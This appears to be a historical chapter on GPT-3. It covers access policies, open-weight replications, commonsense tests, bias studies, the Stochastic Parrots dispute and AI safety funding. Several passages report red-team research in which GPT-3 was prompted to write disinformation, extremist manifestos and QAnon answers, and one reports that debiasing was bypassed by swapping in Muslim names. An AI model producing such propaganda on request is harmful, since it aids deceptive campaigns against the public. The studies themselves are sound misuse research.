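### A private company as gatekeeper

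Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objected to the power the service gave OpenAI. In The Gradient's *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3*, he argued that if better AI depended on larger models, OpenAI would decide who could have good AI. He asked what principles it would use to decide whom to cut off, and whether academics, charities and new companies could afford its prices. He also worried that OpenAI might study its customers' requests and copy their best ideas. Activists campaigning to regulate technology companies would depend on one of those companies for access to the model.

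OpenAI's main safety argument was that it could withdraw access. Riedl objected to that same power, which a company could use against critics as well as spammers. OpenAI published its rules, but it also wrote and enforced them, and it could change them.

Cameron largely accepted the objection, saying that small companies should not decide what people do with technology, but that OpenAI had to "in the absence of any decent regulatory regime or norms". Selling access does make regulation easier, because a government can order a company to block a particular use of its service, whereas it would have to pursue every user of a downloaded model separately. But until a government acts, the company still decides which uses to allow.

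### The licence to Microsoft

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3, and said the deal would help democratise AI. GeekWire reported that other customers could still use OpenAI's service, but only Microsoft would get the underlying code. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, told the site that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI". Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI’s GPT-3* reported that Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left, tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

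Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was more sympathetic. He told GeekWire that OpenAI had to become more commercial to compete with corporate laboratories, and that he didn't begrudge OpenAI the change.

OpenAI (2020) said in its own announcement that the deal had "no impact on continued access" through its service. This addressed the fear that OpenAI would shut out other customers, but not the complaint that one of the world's richest companies had received something nobody else could have.

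OpenAI could have licensed GPT-3 to several companies on the same safety terms, so preventing misuse did not require an exclusive licence. OpenAI openly gave both commercial and safety reasons, but outsiders could not tell how much each had mattered.

### Who copied the service

Several companies soon offered large language models in a similar way. AI21 Labs, which had withheld its largest GPT-2-style model in 2019, sold access to its Jurassic-1-Jumbo model. The Canadian company Cohere and the Chinese company Inspur also offered their models through APIs.

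AI21 and Cohere adopted rules much like OpenAI's in addition to copying its business, which alone would not necessarily have meant that they shared its safety concerns. In AI21's terms of use, the company's own name linked to OpenAI's Charter in many places, apparently by mistake, so whoever drafted the terms had been reading OpenAI's documents closely.

In June 2022 the three companies jointly published *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022). The guidelines recommended that developers ban harmful uses and enforce the bans with measures such as rate limits, filters, monitoring and approval of products before launch. They also recommended that developers test their models, document known weaknesses and publish what they learned about misuse. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft provided supporting statements. The guidelines were voluntary, and the companies called them preliminary,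 but they turned practices OpenAI had introduced for one product into advice for the whole industry.

Some developers did not sell access at all. Google kept LaMDA and PaLM private in early 2022. Iulia Turc, a former Google software engineer, said ethical concerns were the main reason for withholding such models, and that her managers were genuinely worried about the models "falling into the wrong hands".

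### Who published weights instead

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online chat group for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. One of its founders was Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 a year earlier. He believed the GPT-3 paper had already done most of the damage. He also thought future models might be very dangerous, and he wanted researchers with little money to be able to study the inner workings of current ones.

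Stella Biderman of EleutherAI later told the US Senate that the group's founders felt OpenAI had stifled research on GPT-3's abilities, limitations and biases by not releasing the model. OpenAI's decision therefore prompted the project, which would have had little purpose if GPT-3 had been free to download.

EleutherAI also argued that withholding models was futile because the most dangerous one per cent of malicious users would do more than 99 per cent of the damage, and they could get such models anyway. The group believed these figures but had not measured them. The misuse OpenAI had stopped shows that plenty of less capable people will also abuse a model if they can get one, but it doesn't show how much harm they would do.

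Computing power was the main obstacle. Google's programme for researchers, which had supplied the machines for Leahy's GPT-2, could not provide enough. Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI, complained that Google was promoting responsible AI while helping others release models it was not accountable for. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company moving into cloud computing, then offered hardware in exchange for help deciding what to buy, but a global chip shortage delayed the equipment.

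| Model | Date | Parameters | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (EleutherAI) | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | Anyone |
| GPT-J (EleutherAI) | June 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | February 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022 | 175 billion | Approved researchers |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone |

Meta was the first to share weights for a model of GPT-3's size. Meta AI complained in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) that only a few wealthy laboratories had full access to such models, and that this slowed work on the models' known faults. It also published its training code and a logbook of the problems its engineers ran into.

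But Meta also restricted access, prohibiting commercial use and choosing who could have the full model. By late July it had received more than 4,500 requests and approved 668 organisations, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022). Unlike OpenAI, Meta had no practical way to monitor what those organisations did with their copies.

*In the Name of Openness* (Giansiracusa, 2022) cautiously preferred Meta's approach. Giansiracusa, a mathematician who had written about fake news, thought that nobody could keep the technology secret forever and that society would regulate it better if more people understood it. He also noted that OpenAI's service already made text very cheap to produce, so a propagandist who escaped its monitoring would have little need for a free model.

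BLOOM, a multilingual model, came from BigScience, a large international collaboration organised by Hugging Face. Its developers said they wanted universities, non-profits and smaller companies to be able to study large language models, which these groups could hardly do at the time.

### How long GPT-3 stayed scarce

The public could download a model comparable to GPT-2 within seven months of GPT-2's announcement. It took about two years for any outside researchers to get the weights of a model as large as GPT-3. Cameron had expected OpenAI's lead to last "a year, at best".

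Most of the delay came from the cost of computing and difficult engineering. A researcher who compared nine models of this kind in 2022 estimated that access to OpenAI's training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months on its 20-billion-parameter model, and Meta about two weeks. The lack of a ready-made collection of training text delayed EleutherAI by perhaps another month. These were informed guesses with wide margins of error, but they suggest that keeping the code and data private added fairly little to the delay.

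OpenAI tightly restricted access to GPT-3, but it had also made the model easier to copy by publishing the settings it used for training. EleutherAI based its own settings on these because it could not afford to test many alternatives. The same researcher estimated that this kind of information saved about 8 per cent of the computing needed to copy GPT-3, or roughly $440,000.

Developers still use both approaches. In its 2024 submission, OpenAI endorsed open release as well as paid services, and noted that it had published the weights of some of its other models. As of December 2026, the strongest models available to the public, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are sold as services. The best models with published weights are Chinese and some months behind, so a developer that restricts its newest model can now expect people to be able to download something similar within months.

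## Press and expert reactions to GPT-3, 2020 to 2021

In the summer of 2020, only people OpenAI had approved could use GPT-3, so everyone else learned about it from them. Many of these early users were amazed. Other researchers doubted that the model understood anything it wrote, and some began testing how people might misuse it or whom its text might harm.

### The demonstrations of July 2020

Throughout July 2020, people with access to GPT-3 posted examples of what they had got it to do. Sharif Shameem described parts of a web page in ordinary English, such as five buttons in random colours, and the model wrote code that often worked. Others had it rewrite legal language in plain English or converse as Ada Lovelace. The pseudonymous writer Gwern collected many of these examples, but was mostly interested in poetry and parody. Gwern (2020), in *GPT-3*, measured progress by how much output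 had to be thrown away. Finding one poem worth showing had meant generating 50 to 100 with the full GPT-2, compared with about five with GPT-3.

That was one enthusiast's taste, and people posted the attempts that had worked. But nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to design web pages or write parodies, and people with no technical training could look for new abilities by changing the prompt.

The press was impressed but wary. MIT Technology Review, for example, titled its article *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the hype was excessive. Nine philosophers gave their views in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, edited by Annette Zimmermann, and some discussed whether the model brought human-like general intelligence closer. Some people who worried about future AI were already basing forecasts on GPT-3.

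### GPT-3 as a blogger and columnist

Liam Porr, a Berkeley student, passed off GPT-3's self-help articles as human writing for two weeks. One article reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Porr's readers did not know they were taking part in a test, which made his blog more realistic than a survey in some ways, though it was not a controlled experiment.

On 8 September 2020 The Guardian published an essay headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Its editors had asked for about 500 words on why people have nothing to fear from AI. They also supplied an opening in which the writer introduces itself as an AI and promises not to destroy humanity. Porr fed these instructions to GPT-3 and got eight different essays. The editors picked the parts they liked best, cut lines and reordered some passages. They explained this in a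 note under the article, and Bernoff's *Will GPT-3's AI make writers obsolete?* reproduces part of that note.

The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) complained, on the day The Guardian's article appeared, that the article's small print undermined its headline. Some Guardian readers said the editing made it hard to tell how well GPT-3 could write, according to Press Gazette's *Guardian opinion editor was blown away by AI-written comment piece*.

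The critics were right. The Guardian could have printed one essay whole or put all eight online. The editors had also prompted GPT-3 with what to argue, so its statements about humans gave readers little reason to be scared or reassured. The essay nevertheless became a standard example of GPT-3's ability. The following May it appeared in *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a report on disinformation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's summary of the report listed the essay among GPT-3's achievements without mentioning the editing.

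### The cranberry juice test

In August 2020, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in MIT Technology Review that GPT-3's fluency hid a lack of understanding. Their article, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, reported how GPT-3 continued some short everyday stories.

In one story, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You have a bad cold and can't smell it, but you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's continuation had the door sawn in half. Its continuation of a third story, about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, ended with somebody founding the Cremation Association of North America.

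Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how people use words in relation to other words, but nothing about the world. They thought it wrote "You are now dead" because phrases like that often follow stories like the one in its prompt. They expected more data to make such models more fluent but not more trustworthy.

OpenAI had given many journalists access to GPT-3 but not Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests for them. In MIT Technology Review in August 2020, Marcus and Davis called OpenAI's failure to give them access a serious breach of scientific ethics. Language researchers had made much the same complaint about GPT-2 in February 2019.

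In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) published all 157 results from about 80 prompts. They ran most prompts twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the most probable next word and once with some randomness. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult, first tried them on *AI Dungeon*, and dropped any that the game answered sensibly.

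Some of the magazine's examples look less damning alongside the full results. GPT-3 failed the dining table prompt at one setting, but at the other its answer was that you would have to take the table apart. It gave a reasonable answer to the cigarette prompt at one setting too. The magazine printed only the failures, though it linked to the complete list. The full results are stronger evidence for the complaint that GPT-3 was unreliable than for the claim that it knew nothing about the world.

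The cranberry juice prompt is not a very clean test either. Marcus and Davis also tried it with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant, and at the first setting the drinker ended up in hospital each time. GPT-3's continuations seem to have depended more on the story's structure than on the liquid. But a human writer might continue the story the same way, since there is little reason to mention that a character cannot smell a drink unless something is wrong with it.

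### Better prompts and newer models

Marcus and Davis themselves found a prompt that produced the right answer. It explained that the task was to identify dangerous mixtures and offered two choices, and GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They did not think this vindicated the model, because a user cannot know in advance which wording will work.

Gwern concluded instead that if any prompt produces the right answer, the model must have the relevant knowledge, and that a failure may be the fault of whoever wrote the prompt. Arram Sabeti made a similar point with fiction in *GPT-3* (2020). He ran four slightly different prompts five times each and got stories of very different quality.

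Which argument matters more depends on why someone is testing the model. A hospital considering it for medical advice should side with Marcus and Davis, because it is dangerous to rely on a model that answers correctly only when a question is worded the right way. But Gwern's argument matters more to someone checking whether a model could help an attacker. If the model fails, the tester may have used a bad prompt, and an attacker may find a better one. Safety researchers now call the search for better prompts and methods "elicitation", and it has become a standard difficulty in testing models for dangerous abilities.

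The argument resumed in 2022, when OpenAI had a newer version of GPT-3. Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, tried six of the prompts that the original had failed and scored the new version 4.5 out of 6. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, and he and Davis reran all 80 of their prompts. The table shows four of them.

| Prompt | GPT-3 in 2020 | Alexander's result in 2022 | Davis and Marcus's result in 2022 |
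|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | You die | You take a sip to see if it tastes bad | It will not taste great but is probably fine |
| Table too wide for the doorway | Saw the door in half | Take the legs off the table | Turn the table sideways |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Digression about cremation | The ash makes it more bitter | The ash gets into the lemonade |
| Lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit | Wears the bathing suit to court | Wears it, with an apology to the court | Almost the same answer |

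Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, agreed that the new version gave fewer bizarre answers. But by their strict grading, the success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 per cent, and some answers had got worse. For example, GPT-3 correctly answered in 2020 that there are seven frogs on a log after two of six leave and three join, but in 2022 it answered five. Alexander could not have found such a decline because he had tested only the prompts that GPT-3 had failed.

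The grading was strict. The graders failed one answer about eating soup without a spoon because it suggested asking the waiter for a spoon or, failing that, a fork. Five percentage points on 80 prompts is also only four answers, too few to be strong evidence for or against progress.

Some people suspected that OpenAI was correcting embarrassing answers one at a time. *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) described a question about a meaningless correlation that had once produced nonsense about corn, krill and the Sea of Okhotsk, but now got the same sensible answer every time. Alexander had checked for such corrections by also trying variations on some of Marcus's older questions, and found no sign of cheating.

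Later models easily handle everyday questions like these, which settles the practical part of the dispute. As Alexander expected, the failures were not a lasting limit on systems that learn mainly from text. He credited the improvement to size, but developers had also changed how they trained the models. OpenAI trained the 2022 version to follow instructions, and developers have since trained models to work through a problem before answering.

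Alexander did not think the improvements proved that GPT-3 had real intelligence, and people still disagree about whether its successors understand what they write. Marcus and Davis's worry about reliability applies either way. Model output still sometimes contains confidently worded falsehoods, and people may check it less as mistakes become rarer.

### Could readers recognise GPT-3's news articles?

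OpenAI had tested one possible harm before it released the paper. Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com and had models of different sizes write articles of about 200 words to go with them. About 80 Americans per model then read a mixture of real and machine-written articles and judged whether a person or a model had written each one. Kreps and McCain had picked out the best machine-written articles in their first study of GPT-2, but here a program chose the articles, so nobody could do that.

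To check that people were paying attention, Brown and colleagues gave another group articles from a deliberately bad model. Excluding "don't know" answers, that group judged 86 per cent correctly. In the main test, the figure was 76 per cent for the smallest model and 52 per cent for the full GPT-3, where guessing would give 50. A second test with articles of about 500 words also gave 52 per cent.

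The most deceptive article was about a split in the United Methodist Church over gay marriage. Only 12 per cent of judgements about it were right. GPT-3 had written that about a tenth of the church left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren, but the Brethren merged with the Methodists that year. The error was plausible church history, so readers looking for signs of a machine did not recognise it as one.

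The test did not measure whether people believed the articles or changed their minds after reading them. Its readers were ordinary internet users with no practice at spotting patterns in GPT-3's writing. But later studies have mostly confirmed that the task is hard. According to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a research survey, people also struggle to recognise GPT-3's tweets, and they look for the wrong clues. They tend to think grammatical text with short words is human, although people write less grammatically than models and use slightly longer words.

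### From believable text to persuasive text

CSET researchers tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. It did best at producing many short messages on a theme, such as climate change denial. It could also write stories to fit a headline and, with little help, slant existing news reports. It easily imitated the style of QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a secret cabal opposed to Donald Trump, although CSET could not say how believers would respond. When it was asked for messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups, its output contained stereotypes and racist language.

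For the sixth task, people selected messages that GPT-3 had written about American policy and showed them to survey respondents. After reading five short messages against sanctions on China, twice as many respondents opposed the sanctions. Respondents answered the survey straight after reading, so the result does not show whether they held these opinions for long. It also does not show whether messages written by people would have worked just as well.

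Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted CSET's conclusion that no existing system could take over all the work of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 American election. But a skilled operator with GPT-3 could produce far more text than before. CSET recommended that defenders look for the fake accounts spreading the messages instead of trying to work out who or what had written them.

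Stanford HAI's *AI Generated Propaganda* (2024) later supplied the missing comparison with human propaganda. Its survey used six articles from real covert foreign campaigns and GPT-3 articles on the same subjects. About 24 per cent of people who had read nothing agreed with the articles' claims, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the real propaganda and 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's. When people edited the prompts and picked the best articles, GPT-3's were at least as persuasive as the originals. CSET had therefore been right that a person working with GPT-3 could write effective propaganda. The study did not test whether propagandists could get such articles to many readers, which is often harder than writing them.

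### Extremist writing without the extra training

The Middlebury Institute had to train GPT-2 on extremist writing for 10 to 12 hours before it could imitate a manifesto, but GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the prompt. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's programme for academics and describe the tests in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*. To avoid picking only the most striking results, they used the first or second answer to each prompt.

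The researchers first asked GPT-3 neutral questions about QAnon. It answered that there was no evidence that "Q", the anonymous figure behind the theory, was a military intelligence official. When they put three conspiratorial questions and answers before the same question, GPT-3 answered that Q was a senior government insider exposing the "Deep State". It also continued neo-Nazi forum threads in several voices, wrote antisemitic comments in Russian and produced manifestos in the style of different killers.

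McGuffie and Newhouse were impressed, perhaps too much so, by how well GPT-3 answered questions about extremist groups. They called its answers about the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, generally correct, but these included the false claim that the group's commander, Dmitry Utkin, had sat in the Russian parliament since 2016. This error would matter to a researcher looking for information about Wagner, but probably not to somebody writing propaganda.

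The researchers judged GPT-3's text mainly by whether it had features associated with online radicalisation, such as the appearance of a large and active movement. They did not test whether it persuaded anyone, and recommended a survey to find out. Their results are evidence that GPT-3 could fill an extremist forum with convincing chatter, but much weaker evidence that more people would become violent as a result, since researchers in the field did not agree on how far the internet contributes to violence.

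McGuffie and Newhouse thought OpenAI's safeguards were strong and worried more about copies of GPT-3 that had none. Their view supported OpenAI's decision to keep the weights private. They also had a stake in good relations with OpenAI, which had given them access to GPT-3, although they hardly played down what the model could do. The press covered their study shortly before the American election, for example in VentureBeat's *Cutting-edge language models can produce convincing misinformation if we don’t stop them*.

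### Two Muslims walked into a

GPT-3 could also produce harmful text without being asked to. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had it complete the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They classed 66 completions as violent because these contained words such as "bomb" or "shooting". When the phrase was about Christians, about 15 per cent of completions were violent. They also had GPT-3 complete the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to", and it produced "terrorist" or a related word 23 per cent of the time.

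Abid and colleagues measured violence crudely, by counting words. Their list included "shot" and "ax", and they counted partial matches, so "shots of vodka" and "taxi" would have registered as violent. But they used the same list for every religion, so false matches are unlikely to explain such a large difference. GPT-3 also varied the weapons and settings, which suggests that it had learned a general association and was not repeating particular headlines.

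Putting a compliment in front of the phrase reduced the share of violent completions from 66 to 46 per cent across 50 positive adjectives, and to 20 per cent with the six best. "Calm" made little difference, while "hard-working" and "luxurious" were effective. They seem to have worked by changing the subject, since stories about luxurious Muslims were often about money. The method was impractical because it steered every answer towards an irrelevant topic.

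OpenAI later trained a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions and avoid toxic text. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, repeated the experiment on this version and found few violent completions and only a weak bias. But when they replaced the word "Muslims" with common Muslim names, the violent completions returned. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (2023) found that even the limited improvement had largely disappeared in ChatGPT. The training had mostly changed how the model responded to the names of religions, so a test that used only those names would have missed the problem.

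### The players of *AI Dungeon*

While researchers were writing about propaganda and extremism, many of GPT-3's users were playing *AI Dungeon*. OpenAI found sexual stories involving children and asked the game's developer, Latitude, to add a filter, which it did in April 2021. Latitude also said its staff might read private stories that the filter flagged.

Many players were furious because they had thought of the game as a private place to make things up, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Some also complained that GPT-3 had introduced sexual themes unprompted, so they were being punished for text the model had written. This was a fair objection to blaming players for every flagged story, but the model's unprompted sexual content was also a good reason to have a filter.

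Some players moved to NovelAI, a competing service that launched that summer and promised privacy. It ran on models that EleutherAI had published, so OpenAI had no say in what NovelAI's customers wrote. Social networks already knew that stopping abuse can mean reading what users had thought was private, and the episode was an early case of AI companies facing the same problem.

### "Stochastic Parrots"

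The most influential criticism of large language models in this period was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues asked whether such models could be too big. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. According to UW News, Bender described the paper as the first exhaustive review of research on the risks of these models' rapid growth.

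"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with the money spent and the carbon emitted in training large language models. It argued that rich companies gain most from the models, while people in poor countries suffer most from climate change and are least likely to speak a language the models handle well.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that even a huge collection of web pages over-represents people who write a lot online. OpenAI chose GPT-2's training pages through links on Reddit, for example, and two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Crude filters can make this worse. Removing every page that contains a word from a list of obscenities also removes pages where gay and transgender people use some of those words about themselves. The paper added that when a collection is too large to document, nobody can say what a model has learned from it.

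Bender and colleagues then argued that a language model strings words together according to how they occurred in its training text, without reference to meaning. They called such a system a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). People who read fluent text assume that somebody meant something by it, so they may take a model's errors and prejudices more seriously than they should. The Methodist article is an example.

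"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) raised the concern that the race for bigger models was drawing researchers away from other approaches to language. It recommended that developers weigh the costs before starting, choose and document their data carefully, and consider who might suffer if a model goes wrong.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" has held up better on training data than on meaning. Abid and colleagues had already found the kind of bias it predicted. Its claim that language models do not understand meaning faces the same difficulties as Marcus and Davis's, since later models can do a great deal that few people would expect of a system without understanding. But most of the paper's warnings do not depend on that claim, because a model that understood language could still be biased, expensive and trained on text nobody had checked.

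### Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru left Google in December 2020, three months before Bender and colleagues presented the paper at a conference. Gebru and Google disagree about whether she resigned.

In Gebru's account, managers told her in November to withdraw the paper or take Google employees' names off it, and would not say who had objected. She replied that she would remove her name if Google explained how it had reached its decision and met some other conditions, and that otherwise she would arrange a date to leave. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said she had been fired, and Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* describes it the same way.

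Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had resigned after Google refused her conditions. He said the paper had gone to internal reviewers only a day before its deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that it ignored too much relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had criticised the company's record on diversity and suggested that colleagues stop their diversity work.

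Both sides agree that Gebru had talked about leaving at a later date and that Google ended her employment at once, so "resigned" is a questionable description of her departure. Dean's account of the review was also open to question. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive information, never for the quality of the literature review. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper nine days after Gebru's departure.

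Dean had a better case on one detail, an emissions estimate that Bender and colleagues had cited. The estimate was that a particular way of designing and training a language model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. In 2021 the computer scientist David Patterson, with Dean and others, calculated that this was about 88 times too high for the way Google had actually done it. They were not neutral, but they also estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, so the general concern about energy was reasonable.

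Errors like that are a reason to revise a paper, and Google could have asked for changes, but its actions made the paper famous instead. In February 2021 it also fired Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-leader and co-author, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

After Google tried to hold back a paper about the dangers of a technology it sold, outsiders had a concrete reason to doubt whether a company's researchers could speak freely about the risks of its products. The earlier debate over GPT-2 had been about whether a laboratory should withhold a model that might be dangerous.

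### Present harms and future catastrophe

Before Gebru's departure, researchers who studied discrimination and other present harms already had little to do with those who feared that a future AI might escape human control. The two groups published at different conferences and read different literature. Her departure probably made the division worse.

Google's pushing out of Gebru and Mitchell changed how many ethics researchers saw AI companies. Gebru later founded an independent institute with money from charitable foundations, so that no technology company could veto its work. Many researchers who feared catastrophe kept working at or with OpenAI and other laboratories because they wanted to influence whoever built the most powerful systems. To someone who had watched what happened at Google, that could look naive or complicit.

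The two groups had also drawn opposite conclusions from GPT-3. Gwern saw it as evidence that simply making models bigger might lead to general intelligence, and this alarmed people who feared such an intelligence. Bender and colleagues saw a system that produced text without understanding it. If they were right, talk of machines taking over was hype that made the companies' products sound more powerful than they were.

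The disagreement became an open quarrel after ChatGPT's release. In late 2022 Gebru wrote in Wired that the effective altruism movement, which funded much of the work on catastrophic risk, was promoting a dangerous idea of AI safety. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, said that the concerns of Gebru and her colleagues were not as "existentially serious" as machines taking over.

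In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4. The first work it cited was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". The paper's authors replied within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling synthetic media, but accused it of spreading fear about imaginary "powerful digital minds" while ignoring the people AI was already harming.

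## Funding for AI safety after GPT-2 and GPT-3

Much of the money for research on catastrophic risks from AI has come from a few wealthy donors. Many of them are connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. The whole field spent about $9 million in 2017, and its main funders gave around $550 million in 2025.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 could have contributed to this growth through bloggers, who argued that making models bigger would eventually produce general intelligence. Those arguments could have led some funders to expect powerful AI sooner and to move grants towards work on language models. The grants did move, and the funders explained why, but it is much harder to show that funders changed their forecasts or that the bloggers persuaded them to.

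### The argument that scale would be enough

In February 2019 Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that GPT-2 was a step towards general intelligence (audio version in SSC Podcast, 2019). A machine-learning researcher had told him that the model merely served up a blend of the internet. Alexander replied that people do the same thing. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence word for word, a more careful one changes the wording, and the most careful keeps only the concept, which nobody calls plagiarism any more. In his view GPT-2 differed from a human writer mainly in "how finely we blend it".

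His companion essay, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, gave a reason to think that prediction could lead to understanding. According to one theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and acquires concepts because they improve its predictions. For example, someone who has the concept of a bird can hear chirping and predict that a winged animal may appear. A program that predicts text might acquire concepts in the same way. The analogy made the idea plausible, but it could not show how large a model would have to be or whether something else was needed.

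The blogger Sarah Constantin read the same samples and was more struck by how little attention readers pay. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, she wrote that GPT-2's text looked normal when she skimmed it but stopped making sense when she concentrated. In its imitation of *The Lord of the Rings*, for example, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Some of her acquaintances could not find the errors even when she asked them to look. She thought machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but generally not deliberate reasoning. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient, Gary Marcus also rejected the idea that GPT-2 was intelligent, although he granted that it worked remarkably well in many ways.

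Gwern made the case for scale in much more detail after GPT-3 came out. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) argues that a simple design, trained on enough varied data with enough computing power, will develop sophisticated abilities because developing them is the easiest way to keep improving its predictions.

Gwern measured the errors in bits per character, where lower numbers mean better predictions of the next letter. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5, and learning which words go together reduces it to below 3. Between 1 and 2 bits, the text sounds human for a few sentences. People score about 0.7. The remaining errors are rare but involve reasoning, such as forgetting that a character died ten sentences ago. Gwern argued that a model would have to understand what it was reading to eliminate them all.

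GPT-3 mattered because its errors kept falling at the predicted rate. The formula Gwern used puts the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, at 2.57 × C<sup>−0.048</sup>, where C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more computation would reduce it to 1.24. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by only about 10 per cent, but Gwern saw no sign that the improvement was about to stop.

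Gwern also calculated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but this seems to be a mistake, because the GPT-2 figure is in bits and the formula uses a larger unit. In matching units, the loss fell by about a quarter. The correction does not change the shape of the curve, but it suggests that GPT-3's new abilities came from a smaller improvement in prediction.

Gwern admitted that nobody could say which abilities the next reduction would bring. Gwern had never found the theoretical argument convincing by itself, since a model might need more text than exists or might spend all its capacity on memorising facts. The results changed Gwern's mind. They also led Gwern to dismiss AI researchers' reassurances about risk, on the grounds that the researchers had not predicted GPT-3 and had no theory of why it worked.

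*larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay responding to Gwern and others, predicted that bigger models would produce more text that sounded like abstract reasoning but would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. This prediction now looks wrong, since later models can solve hard mathematical problems, though that ability did not come from scale alone.

These essays appeared on a few specialist blogs, and the wider field was slow to agree with them. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern's follow-up two years later, recalls that the GPT-3 paper first met with "much scoffing" about the waste of training such a large model. In 2020, Gwern thought that Google's labs did not believe in scaling and that an arms race was unlikely. Both the doubters and Gwern underestimated how soon large companies would spend heavily on bigger models.

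### A forecast based on the brain

Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was the largest funder of AI safety. In 2020 it asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The date affects how quickly a foundation should spend and what it should fund, since research that takes thirty years is a poor investment if the technology arrives in ten.

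Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* forecasts when "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, might arrive. She first estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Since nobody had built one, she used biology for comparison. A low estimate is based on the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and a very high one on all the computation animal brains performed during evolution. Other estimates are based on the training needed for a neural network that does roughly as much computing as a brain.

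The computing needed to train such a network depends heavily on how long feedback on its performance takes to arrive. A language model gets feedback after every word, but a system learning to run a company might get it only after months, so each lesson would take far more computing. Cotra assigned probabilities to short, medium and long delays. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* notes that she also left a 10 per cent chance that all her estimates were much too low.

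She then estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative model. Computing gets cheaper, training methods get more efficient, and companies become willing to spend more. If the model needed a million times GPT-3's computing power, for example, training it would become feasible once computing was 100 times cheaper, methods were 100 times more efficient and budgets were 100 times larger. Combining the probabilities for each year gave a forecast centred on the 2050s.

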